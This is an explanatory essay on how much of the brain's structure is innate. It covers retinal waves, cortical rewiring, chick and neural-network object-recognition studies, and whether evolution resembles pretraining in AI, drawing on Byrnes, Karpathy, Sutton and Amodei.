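Many animals can do difficult things within hours of birth, so their brains cannot start as blank networks. Genes and development set the broad layout of the brain. They also build many complete circuits in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, and the hypothalamus, a small region that controls hunger and other drives. Most connection strengths in the cortex seem to depend on activity and experience. An ability present at birth is not necessarily innate, though, because some learning takes place in the womb or egg.

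### What newborn animals can do

A foal usually stands within an hour or two of birth and can run within a day, while a human baby takes about a year to walk. Much of this gap comes from the timing of birth. Martin Garwicz and colleagues (2009) compared 24 mammal species and found that adult brain mass explained 94 per cent of the variation in age at first walking, when they counted age from conception. A mare carries her foal for about 11 months, so its nervous system is more mature at birth than a baby's. A foal moves its legs in the womb but cannot practise walking there, so its ability to walk seems to come mostly from growth.

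Some newborn animals can also judge depth by sight. In 1960 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk put young animals on a board beside a sheet of glass with a drop beneath it. Chicks less than a day old, and kids and lambs that could barely stand, avoided the glass over the drop. Human babies could take the test only once they could crawl, after months of seeing, so it couldn't show whether they were born with this ability.

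Orb-weaving spiders build webs without watching another spider do it. Experimenters raised young spiders in tubes too narrow for a web, and the spiders built normal webs after their release. This is very good evidence that the skill is innate, but a spider has only about 100,000 neurons, few enough for a genome to specify much of their wiring.

Imprinting combines innate and learned behaviour. A newly hatched chick approaches a conspicuous moving object, usually its mother, and learns to recognise and follow it. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues found that chicks raised in the dark came to prefer a stuffed hen to other objects, and that the hen's head and neck mattered most. When the researchers damaged one part of the pallium, chicks no longer preferred the object they had imprinted on, but they still preferred things that look like hens. The innate and learned preferences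 therefore depend on different parts of the brain.

### Waves in the retina before the eyes open

Mice keep their eyes closed for about two weeks after birth, yet they can detect movement as soon as they open them. This is partly explained by retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that start in the retina without light and spread across it. According to *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern*, a wave occurs about once a minute, and researchers have found waves in most common vertebrates, including chicks, turtles, cats and rats.

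Retinal waves can organise wiring because neighbouring cells fire together as a wave passes. If their axons reach the same target cell, their signals arrive together and strengthen each other's synapses, as in Hebb's rule. Axons from distant parts of the retina fire at different times and tend to lose their connections to that cell. Each part of the target area therefore ends up with input from one small patch of the retina, which produces an orderly map. Axons from the left and right eyes separate in the same way, because the two eyes' waves are not synchronised.

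*A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* divides retinal waves in mice into three stages: diffuse activity before birth, slow and coherent waves for about the first ten days after birth, and faster waves after that. At one wave a minute, the second stage would produce about 14,000 waves. *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* describes an imaging study by James Ackman and colleagues, which found that in living mice the waves reached the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem, with their pattern in space and time intact.

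The waves may also provide practice at seeing movement. *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that in the days before a mouse's eyes open, the waves tend to travel in the direction the scene will later move across its retina as it runs forward. Disrupting these waves impaired the later development of cells that detect the direction of movement.

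Mice that lack one receptor do not have normal retinal waves in their first week. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development of direction selectivity maps in mouse retina* reports that their retinas could barely distinguish directions of horizontal movement, although the relevant cells were present and responded to light. Depriving normal mice of visual experience had little effect. Early spontaneous activity therefore seems to matter more than vision for this circuit, but nobody knows how it acts, and losing the receptor may have other effects.

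The wiring that waves of neural activity produce is innate if "innate" means present before any learning from the outside world. But the waves change synapses by much the same process as learning does, so the genome does not have to specify each synapse.

### Firing sequences in tissue without senses

Brain organoids are small balls of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. They have no eyes, ears or body. *Brain Organoids*, a review, reports that they develop several types of neuron and working synapses, and are active without stimulation. In *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*, researchers recorded this activity with dense arrays of electrodes and used the timing of spikes to infer which cells were connected. They found many weak connections and far fewer strong ones.

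Tjitse van der Molen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Preconfigured neuronal firing sequences in human brain organoids* that during bursts of activity, some neurons fired at nearly the same point every time, while the timing of others varied. They found these firing sequences in human and mouse organoids and in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in cultures of cortical neurons that had been separated and left to reconnect, so the way the tissue grows seems to matter. They concluded that the sequences come from a structure established in development and not from experience.

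The result shows that cortical tissue can organise its activity without sensory input. It does not show that the sequences are useful, because an organoid has no task to perform. The organoid's own activity may also have changed its synapses, as happens during retinal waves.

### Why do cortical areas appear in the same places?

In most people, a patch on the underside of the brain, usually larger on the right, responds more strongly to faces than to other things. Language depends mainly on areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. People with very different upbringings have these areas in similar places, which suggests that their positions are fixed before experience.

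However, a brain area can have a predictable position without having evolved for its job. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, probably too recent for evolution to have produced a reading area, but in people who can read, a patch that responds to written words appears in a predictable place. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. Each child's brain connections at five predicted where the patch would appear at eight. Innate long-range connections may therefore determine which area learns a skill, even if the skill is too recent to have evolved.

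The evidence about faces is mixed. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2017) raised three monkeys without letting them see any faces. The monkeys developed patches for other things, such as hands, though not the usual face patches. But N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) found that people blind from birth had a face area in the usual place, which responded when they touched 3D-printed faces. Experience of faces may be necessary, though it may not have to be visual, while connections determine where the area develops.

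### Changing what the cortex receives

To test how far input determines what a cortical area does, Mriganka Sur and colleagues (1988) sent signals from the eye to the auditory cortex. They used ferrets because these are born with very immature brains. In newborns, they damaged the usual targets of axons from the retina and removed the sound input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Axons from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus.

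In the adult ferrets, cells in the auditory cortex responded to light. Jitendra Sharma and colleagues (2000) found that many responded most to lines at a particular angle, and that cells tuned to similar angles formed a map like the one in normal visual cortex, but less orderly. Laurie von Melchner and colleagues (2000) tested whether the ferrets could use these signals. They rewired one hemisphere in each ferret, then trained the animals to go to one spout for light and another for sound, showing the light only to the normal hemisphere. When light reached only the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets usually went to the spout for light.

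The experiments are strong evidence that the pattern of input shapes local circuits. But the rewired area was already cortex, with its usual layers and cell types, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether those are innate. The less orderly map suggests that auditory cortex isn't fully interchangeable with visual cortex.

Blindness is a natural version of the experiment. Norihiro Sadato and colleagues (1996) found that the visual cortex of people who had lost their sight early was active when they read Braille. Leonardo Cohen and colleagues (1997) showed that this activity helped them read, because disrupting the visual cortex with magnetic pulses caused early-blind people to make mistakes in Braille but did not impair sighted people on a similar touch task. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2011) found that the visual cortex of people blind from birth also responds to spoken language.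 The visual cortex evolved to process images, but its wiring does not limit it to vision.

In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens for two or three months. Almost no cells in the kittens' visual cortex then responded to that eye, while closing an adult cat's eye had no comparable effect. Closing both eyes did less damage than one might expect from the effect of closing one, so the open eye's axons had probably been taking over territory from the closed eye's. Hubel and Wiesel had also found cells that responded best to lines at particular angles in very young kittens without visual experience. Some of the circuitry is therefore present before vision, and vision is needed to keep and refine it.

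Early deprivation in humans affects more than the senses. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned 136 young children in Romanian institutions to either foster care or continued institutional care. At four and a half, the average IQ was 81 in the foster group and 73 in the institutional group. Children from the same city who had never lived in an institution averaged 109, although that comparison was not randomised. The eight-point gap between the randomised groups is good evidence that early experience affects general ability, but it does not identify which parts of the brain were responsible.

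### Which parts learn from scratch?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, proposes a division that fits much of this evidence. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), he argues that the cortex, cerebellum and striatum (a structure beneath the cortex involved in choosing actions) start out useless to the animal and become useful only by learning during its lifetime. These parts make up over 90 per cent of the human brain's volume. He argues that the hypothalamus and brainstem do not learn from scratch and work from birth.

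His main comparison is to a network that starts from random weights. Its layers, learning rule and settings can be elaborate, but its output is useless until training begins. Genes could likewise give the cortex a detailed plan of connections between areas, different learning speeds in different places, and periods when it learns most easily. Learning from scratch therefore differs from a blank slate, which would have no such structure.

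It also allows for many innate behaviours. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. An innate goal can also train the rest of the brain. Byrnes gives the example of a bird born with a standard for a good song but without knowing how to sing it. The bird could learn the song by trial and error, and an observer would reasonably call the result innate.

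Byrnes agrees with Zador that much animal behaviour is innate, but they differ over where in the brain the innate part is. Zador treats the brain mostly as a whole, so on his view the cortex could contain useful circuits at birth. Byrnes objects that Zador overlooks the possibility that the cortex and the brainstem are completely different in this respect.

He argues partly from newborn behaviour, which seems to need little cortex. He cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, which argues that the human cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. He also argues that the cortex has a similar structure everywhere, yet different areas handle vision, language and planning. A common learning algorithm with different inputs would explain this, and the ferret experiments support it.

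His most specific argument concerns the cerebellum's granule cells, which seem to mix incoming signals in random combinations, at least among close neighbours. Even genetically identical flies differ in the equivalent connections. If the combinations are random, the next cells' responses to them cannot be set in advance and have to be learned.

A neuroscientist replying to Byrnes objected that orderly maps and cells that prefer particular angles appear in the cortex of animals that have never seen anything. The neuroscientist also argued that edges have existed for as long as eyes, so evolution would have favoured built-in detectors for them, and that it is unclear when a growing brain counts as "initialised", because activity is already changing cells while they are still moving and forming synapses. Byrnes's position allows learning before birth, including from retinal waves, so the maps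 do not refute it. But this makes the claim harder to test, because any useful cortical circuit in a newborn could have been learned in the womb.

One way to test Zador's view against Byrnes's would be to remove or silence the cortex of a newborn animal. If the animal lost most of its innate abilities, that would favour Zador's view. The existing evidence leans towards Byrnes, since Jaak Panksepp and colleagues (1994) found that young rats still played with each other after their cortex was removed soon after birth. But rats are immature at birth, so a test on lambs or foals, which can see and walk almost at once, would be more informative.

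The second experiment would block all activity in the cortex before birth and restore it afterwards. If cortical circuits then produced useful behaviour immediately, they could not have learned it. But blocking activity without damaging neurons is difficult, and nobody has done the whole experiment.

### Chicks and networks raised in the same room

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has tested how much innate structure is needed to recognise an object from a new angle. In the original experiment, which Wood published in 2013, each chick hatched in darkness and then lived alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For a week, the only object it saw was a virtual one that rocked through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, one screen showed this object, often from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. A trial counted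 as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object.

In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) report that newborn chicks chose correctly between a familiar and an unfamiliar object in 79 per cent of trials when the angle was familiar and 69 per cent when it was new. Chance was 50 per cent. The task was difficult because some new views of the familiar object differed more from what the chick had seen than the unfamiliar object did, so a chick that compared the images point by point would often have chosen wrongly.

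The laboratory then built a virtual copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around. It trained artificial networks only on those images. The networks learned without labels, for example by giving similar internal codes to images that occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other and different codes to images far apart in time.

The most complete comparison is Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, which used data from 35 chicks. Most of its networks were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and so have some knowledge of space built in. The researchers tested each design before and after training:

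| Convolutional network | Before training | After training | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from timing | 52.5% | 77.2% | 24.7 points |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of images | 60.1% | 88.9% | 28.8 points |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of images | 76.1% | 80.3% | 4.2 points |

Structure and learning could partly replace each other. The 34-layer network did well with random weights because its design already suited images, and learning added little. The 4-layer network started near chance and had to learn almost everything. This comparison is useful in the dispute about brains because a newborn animal's high score does not show how much comes from knowledge and how much from a suitable brain layout.

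However, the scores make the networks seem more similar to the chicks than they are. The researchers froze each network and trained a simple readout on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, then tested the readout on the twelfth. The chicks received no labels and had not seen the object from 11 ranges before the test. When the researchers trained the readout on only one range, scores fell but stayed well above chance. In a stricter test without labels, they trained a decoder to reconstruct images of the chick's familiar object. For the convolutional network that learned from timing and three of four transformers, the decoder reconstructed new views of that object better than views of the unfamiliar one.

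Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have much less spatial structure built in. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) found that they also matched the chicks, though convolutional networks did about 7 points better than the best transformer method. The researchers concluded that transformers need no more data than newborn brains. The transformers trained on 80,000 images, which a chick would see in about four hours if it took in ten images a second and slept half the time. But they went through those images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations, while the laboratory estimates that a chick sees about 3 million images in its first week.

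*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder test, in which 312 simulated agents lived in the virtual chamber and had to move towards the object they recognised. All the chicks imprinted, but only 37 per cent of the agents did. About 87 per cent of the chicks recognised their object from new angles, compared with 5 per cent of the agents. Another 21 per cent of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which often looked more like the original view.

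The agents had small networks and learned from rewards for novelty, which is nearly the opposite of what a chick needs, since a chick approaches what has become familiar. A chick may therefore be born with a goal as well as a brain layout, which fits Byrnes's account and the experiments on damaged chick brains. In the other experiments, the researchers chose the learning goal and the readout, so the networks did not need an innate drive.

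The chicks' learning also has limits that some networks share. Chicks fail to recognise objects from new angles if the objects they were raised with moved too fast or too jerkily. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Across the 12 ranges of angles, nearly all the networks that learned from timing did poorly on the same views as the chicks.

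The chicks also had an advantage over the networks because they had already experienced retinal waves in the egg. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves. The early layers became sensitive to the angles of lines and the later ones to shapes, and units in later layers responded to larger areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have the same three features, but the transformers developed none of them when the researchers shuffled the order of the images.

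The 2026 paper goes too far in concluding that a central role for genes is unnecessary. Genes build the retina that produces the waves, and the simulation copied the waves' properties from recordings of real chicks. The researchers also chose the number of layers and the learning rule. The preference for shape over colour may arise partly because retinal waves contain no colour. The study shows that activity can produce a rough visual hierarchy in a general-purpose network, but not that activity alone does so in an animal.

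### Is brain structure largely innate?

The answer depends on the part of the brain and on what "structure" means. It can mean the large-scale layout, which is which regions exist and how they connect, or the local circuit type, which is which kinds of cell connect within a region, regardless of the strength of each synapse. The entries below are judgements rather than measurements.

| Part | Large-scale layout | Local circuit type | Individual synapse strengths |
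|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm nervous system | Innate | Innate | Mostly innate, adjusted by experience |
| Fruit fly brain | Innate | Innate | Mixed, with learning concentrated in the mushroom bodies |
| Mammal brainstem and hypothalamus | Innate | Mostly innate | Mixed, with some settings learned |
| Striatum and cerebellum | Innate | Mostly innate | Probably mostly learned |
| Sensory cortex | Mostly innate | Innate outline, refined by waves and senses | Mostly set by activity and learning |
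| Language and other higher areas of cortex | Mostly innate, but flexible | Innate outline | Probably almost entirely learned |

The evidence for innate brain structure is strongest for overall layout. Matthijs Verhage and colleagues (2000) studied mice without a protein that neurons need to release chemical signals. The mice's neurons could not communicate at synapses, yet their brains formed layers, fibre pathways and synapses that looked normal before the neurons began to die. Growth alone can therefore produce the basic layout of a mammal's brain. Barabási's genetic rules, which link types of cell, could plausibly specify local circuits too.

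In people, genes cannot have set most adult synapse strengths before birth, because many adult synapses did not exist yet. Peter Huttenlocher and Christian de Courten (1987) counted synapses in the visual cortex of people who had died at various ages. The density peaked about eight months after birth, then fell by 40 per cent or more during childhood. Genes could still influence when synapses form and how many survive.

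Species also differ in how much they can do before they learn from the outside world. A foal must walk and see almost immediately after birth, while a mouse has two weeks to develop before its eyes open and a human baby has years of care. Nobody has measured whether a newborn foal's cortex has more useful wiring than a newborn baby's, or whether the foal just has a more mature brainstem and spinal cord. A spider's brain and the layout of a human brain can fairly be called largely innate, but the strengths of most synapses in the human cortex probably can't.

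## Is evolution to a brain what pretraining is to a model?

People often compare evolution to pretraining because both are slow, resource-intensive, and finished before a learner meets its own tasks. The comparison can mean two things. Evolution might give a newborn brain useful starting weights, as pretraining gives a model weights that later training only adjusts. Or evolution might search for a good network design, learning rule and set of rewards, as an engineer would, and leave the brain to set most of its own weights. Childhood would be a short final stage of training in the first case, and nearly all of training, with a very good algorithm, in the second.

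### Karpathy on starting weights

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving project, gave the best-known version of the starting-weights view. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he notes that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It would not get far if it tried random muscle movements, as a network does at the start of reinforcement learning. He concludes that the zebra's brain starts with powerful weights that evolution encoded in DNA. He thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing, and most of the rest is fine-tuning, or small adjustments to a network that already works.

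AI developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on internet text. This gives billions of weights a useful starting point, so later reinforcement learning doesn't begin with random behaviour. Karpathy describes pretraining as "our crappy evolution," but he thinks the two processes produce different kinds of intelligence. He calls language models "ghosts" because they imitate human documents and never lived as animals.

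In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that DNA cannot list every synapse (the genomic bottleneck), so evolution seems closer to finding the algorithm that learns during life. Karpathy agreed that DNA does not store the weights and that genes encode some learning algorithms, although minutes earlier he had said that evolution must have some way of encoding the weights.

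After this concession, the analogy is mainly that evolution and pretraining both provide a starting point that makes later learning possible. Karpathy says pretraining does two separate things. It gives a model knowledge, and it builds circuits that let the model learn from examples in its prompt (in-context learning). Those circuits are closer to what Patel thinks evolution provides. Karpathy suspects that the knowledge holds models back because they rely on it too much.

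### Byrnes on the search for a design

Byrnes, who argues that the cortex learns from scratch, compares evolution to a search over network designs, settings and reward signals. His earlier post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* illustrates this with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm takes the screen as input and chooses moves, while an outer algorithm edits the inner one to improve its play. In humans, the inner algorithm runs in the brain and the outer one is natural selection. On this view, pretraining corresponds to learning within one brain, and evolution is a level above it.

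One objection to Byrnes is that everyone's cortex folds in much the same way and receives signals from the eyes in a similar place. People's brains therefore tend to learn similar features, which looks like the effect of pretraining. Byrnes replies that a design can strongly influence what a network learns without containing any learned weights. A 12-layer convolutional network and a 12-layer fully connected network will learn very different things from the same data, but nobody calls the choice of convolution pretraining. Two networks with the same design and data can also end up similar even if they start from different random weights.

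Byrnes is right about the terminology, but his point makes it harder to settle the question by watching newborn animals. An animal could do well at birth because of a good design rather than inherited weights, as the untrained 34-layer network did in the chick experiments.

The zebra example doesn't settle the question either, because a zebra's ability to run may come mostly from its brainstem and spinal cord, and Byrnes agrees that the brainstem works from birth. He objects only to calling such circuits knowledge. In his example, the brainstem triggers vomiting when it gets certain signals, but it "knows" how to vomit only in the sense that a thermostat knows when to turn on the heating. The disagreement is about the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, where the evidence leans towards Byrnes's view.

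Retinal waves, bursts of spontaneous activity in the retina before vision begins, suggest that evolution is partly like pretraining. When the brain learns from them, data sets the weights, as in pretraining, but the genome only has to encode how to make the data. This head start, which a model lacks, might also partly explain why a human lifetime seems to involve so much less computation than training a model.

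### Sutton's case against imitation

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks human text is the wrong place to start. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he argued that animals learn by acting and seeing what happens. Nobody gives them examples of the right action, so in his view supervised learning (learning from correct answers) does not occur in nature.

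Sutton also argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. It has no goal beyond predicting text, so it gets no feedback from the world on whether an answer was good. He concluded that pretraining doesn't supply real prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an early guess about a truth that the learner can later check.

Patel answered that pretraining could still be a good base for learning from experience, since models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they had a clear goal. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He accepted that starting with human knowledge is not necessarily harmful, but said that in practice researchers become attached to it and their methods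 lose to ones that scale better.

Patel's other example was hunting seals in the Arctic. Following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, he argued that nobody can work out alone how to find, kill and safely eat a seal, so young people have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. He also said that researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. That claim is hard to reconcile with Herrmann's finding that two-year-olds do much better than chimpanzees on social tasks, including learning from a demonstration.

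In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, with whom he founded a company, took a more moderate position in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton still says no animal learns by supervised learning, because nobody shows it how to move its muscles. A teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but the pupil has to find the mouth movements that produce the word. Javed adds that if he copied Sutton's exact movements, he would make a different sound, because their bodies differ.

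But Sutton now says that prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and Javed says that developers can do as much pretraining as they want. Their main complaint is that the weights of most language models stop changing after release. Sutton expects future robots to start from a copy of an earlier robot's weights and keep learning. Animals cannot inherit a full set of learned weights this way.

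Karpathy agrees with much of this, including that animals do not learn from supervised examples and that people shape language models at every stage. His main reply is about the two usual examples of learning from experience alone, AlphaZero and animals. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go without seeing any human games, but Go is a simple, closed world. Animals start with what evolution gave them.

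This is a good reply to anyone who thinks squirrels learn from nothing. It is a weaker objection to Sutton's search for a better learning algorithm because, if Byrnes is right, a squirrel's genes encode such an algorithm in compact form.

### Evolving networks that still have to learn

The success of language models does not show that brains start as blank as those models do. Engineers choose to start networks from random weights, and nobody has given networks with innate knowledge a fair test. Daniel Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, makes this argument in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* and proposes using a simulation of evolution to set up a fairer test.

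In 2026 two researchers ran a small experiment of this kind, using a method they called evolutionary conditioning. Each generation had four steps:

1. Copy the starting weights of successful parents and add a little random noise.
2. Train each new network briefly on the task with gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error.
3. Score the networks after this training.
4. Choose parents from the top three, and pass on the weights they had before training.

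The last step is the important one. Unlike in the genomic bottleneck experiments, learning affected only which networks had offspring.

The first task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent lasted all 1,000, as did networks produced by ordinary simulated evolution, which selects networks for their performance without any training. After 2,000 generations, the conditioned networks averaged only 5.3 steps, compared with 6.9 for an untrained network. They chose the same direction, left or right, as the successful networks more often than chance, but the researchers did not report whether the conditioned networks learned this task faster.

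The second task did measure learning speed. The networks had to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations of evolution, their error before training was no lower than at the start. But they needed only 148 passes through the data to reach over 99 per cent accuracy, while networks with random weights needed 1,597, about eleven times as many.

This result partly fits each view. The networks inherited weights, as in Karpathy's account, but those weights prepared them to learn without giving them any usable skill, which is closer to what Patel thinks evolution supplies.

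The search also took a lot of training. Each generation had 100 networks, and each trained for 100 passes, so 4,000 generations took 40 million passes. Every later network saved about 1,450 passes, so the search would reduce total training only after about 27,600 networks had used the result. Evolution can make up for such a long search because huge numbers of animals inherit each improvement.

The networks evolved on the same task later used to test them, so the experiment does not show that they became better learners in general. Part of the speed-up may also come from larger weights. The starting weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, with a typical size of about 0.06. Without selection, random noise of 0.01 per generation would accumulate to about 0.01 × √4,000 = 0.63 after 4,000 generations, roughly ten times as large.

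Larger starting weights can speed up training and change the order in which a network learns. In this experiment, ordinary networks learned to separate plants from animals before birds from fish, but the conditioned ones learned all the levels at once. The researchers did not report a control group with randomly chosen parents, which would have shown how much of the effect came from selection.

### How much data does a person get?

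Patel says that Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. *Hostages* estimates that a person encounters 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, 15,000 to 150,000 times fewer. But a person also sees and hears, and one way to include that input is to convert everything into bits.

A token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 16 bits to store, so 15 trillion tokens take 2.4 × 10¹⁴ bits. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings in guinea pigs, that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 3.8 × 10⁸ seconds by age 18, so at that rate their two eyes have sent about 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. The retina has about a million output fibres, so each carries about 10 bits a second. The table assumes the same rate per fibre for hearing, which uses about 30,000 fibres per ear.

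| What counts as a person's data up to 18 | Bits | Compared with Llama 3's text |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read | 2 × 10⁹ to 2 × 10¹⁰ | 15,000 to 150,000 times less |
| Signals from both ears | about 2 × 10¹⁴ | about the same |
| Signals from both eyes | about 8 × 10¹⁵ | about 30 times more |

Counting sensory data can therefore close or reverse the gap, but a bit from the eye is probably worth much less than a bit of text. Both eyes see nearly the same scene, and the scene changes little from one second to the next, while text is a summary by people who already understand the world. Children blind from birth also learn to talk and reason with almost none of the data in the last row, so sight can't be what makes up for the missing trillions of words.

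The data gap between people and models also depends on how we count evolution. Cotra's figures for the evolution anchor imply about 10³⁷ seconds of animal life, which makes any model's training data tiny by comparison. But animals pass on their genes but not their experience, and the human genome can hold only 6.2 × 10⁹ bits. That is about as many bits as there are in the words a person encounters in childhood, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. If we count only what a baby inherits, evolution adds little data, and a person still gets less than 1/10,000 as much as Llama 3.

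Models also retain very little of their training data. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits for each token it trained on. It holds about 320 kilobytes in working memory for each token in its prompt, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago.

Dario Amodei, in Patel's *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), called the difference in data a real puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, because models start from random weights while a human brain starts with its regions already connected. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

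Patel asked why, if models learn so well from a prompt, companies build so many practice environments to teach them to use ordinary software. Amodei said the aim was to produce general ability through variety, as happened when developers moved from narrow collections of text to broad ones, rather than to cover each skill. If he is right, models could become very capable without learning as efficiently as a child.

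### What follows for thresholds

If evolution did much of the learning, human intelligence required more compute than a brain uses in one lifetime. A developer starting from random weights would have to make up for some of evolution's work, though nobody knows how much of the 10⁴¹ FLOP in Cotra's evolution anchor that would take. Some pretraining compute may go toward this, so a model's training compute should not be compared directly with the compute a brain uses in childhood.

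If evolution mainly found a good learning algorithm, the search may have taken an enormous amount of compute, but using the algorithm takes little. In the conditioning experiment, the search took 40 million passes and each later network needed only 148. A developer who knew the brain's algorithm could skip the search. The minimum compute for intelligence would then depend on what people know, and could fall a long way after one discovery.

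The compute spent on training a small language model leaves out much of the compute behind its abilities, just as a child's lifetime compute leaves out evolution. Karpathy expects that a "cognitive core", a model that can reason but looks up most facts, might need only about a billion parameters. At 16 bits each, these would take up two gigabytes, less than three times the capacity of the human genome. Patel thinks the core could be much smaller, since a 20-billion-parameter model released in 2025 already outperformed the original GPT-4, which he puts at over a trillion parameters (OpenAI has not published the number). But Karpathy adds that developers almost always train small models on the output of bigger ones, and the small model's total doesn't include the compute used to train those.

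It is also uncertain how hard it was for evolution to find the brain's basic algorithm. Patel suggests the algorithm may be simple, because animals with squirrel-like intelligence appeared soon after oxygen levels rose about 600 million years ago. But the animals alive soon after that rise were far simpler than squirrels, which are only about 40 million years old.

Karpathy points out that ravens and humans became intelligent separately, with very different brains, which suggests that intelligence may not be so hard to evolve. But birds and mammals share an ancestor that lived more than 300 million years ago, and both may have inherited the same learning algorithm from it. This possibility weakens the evidence, because evolution would have had to find that algorithm only once.
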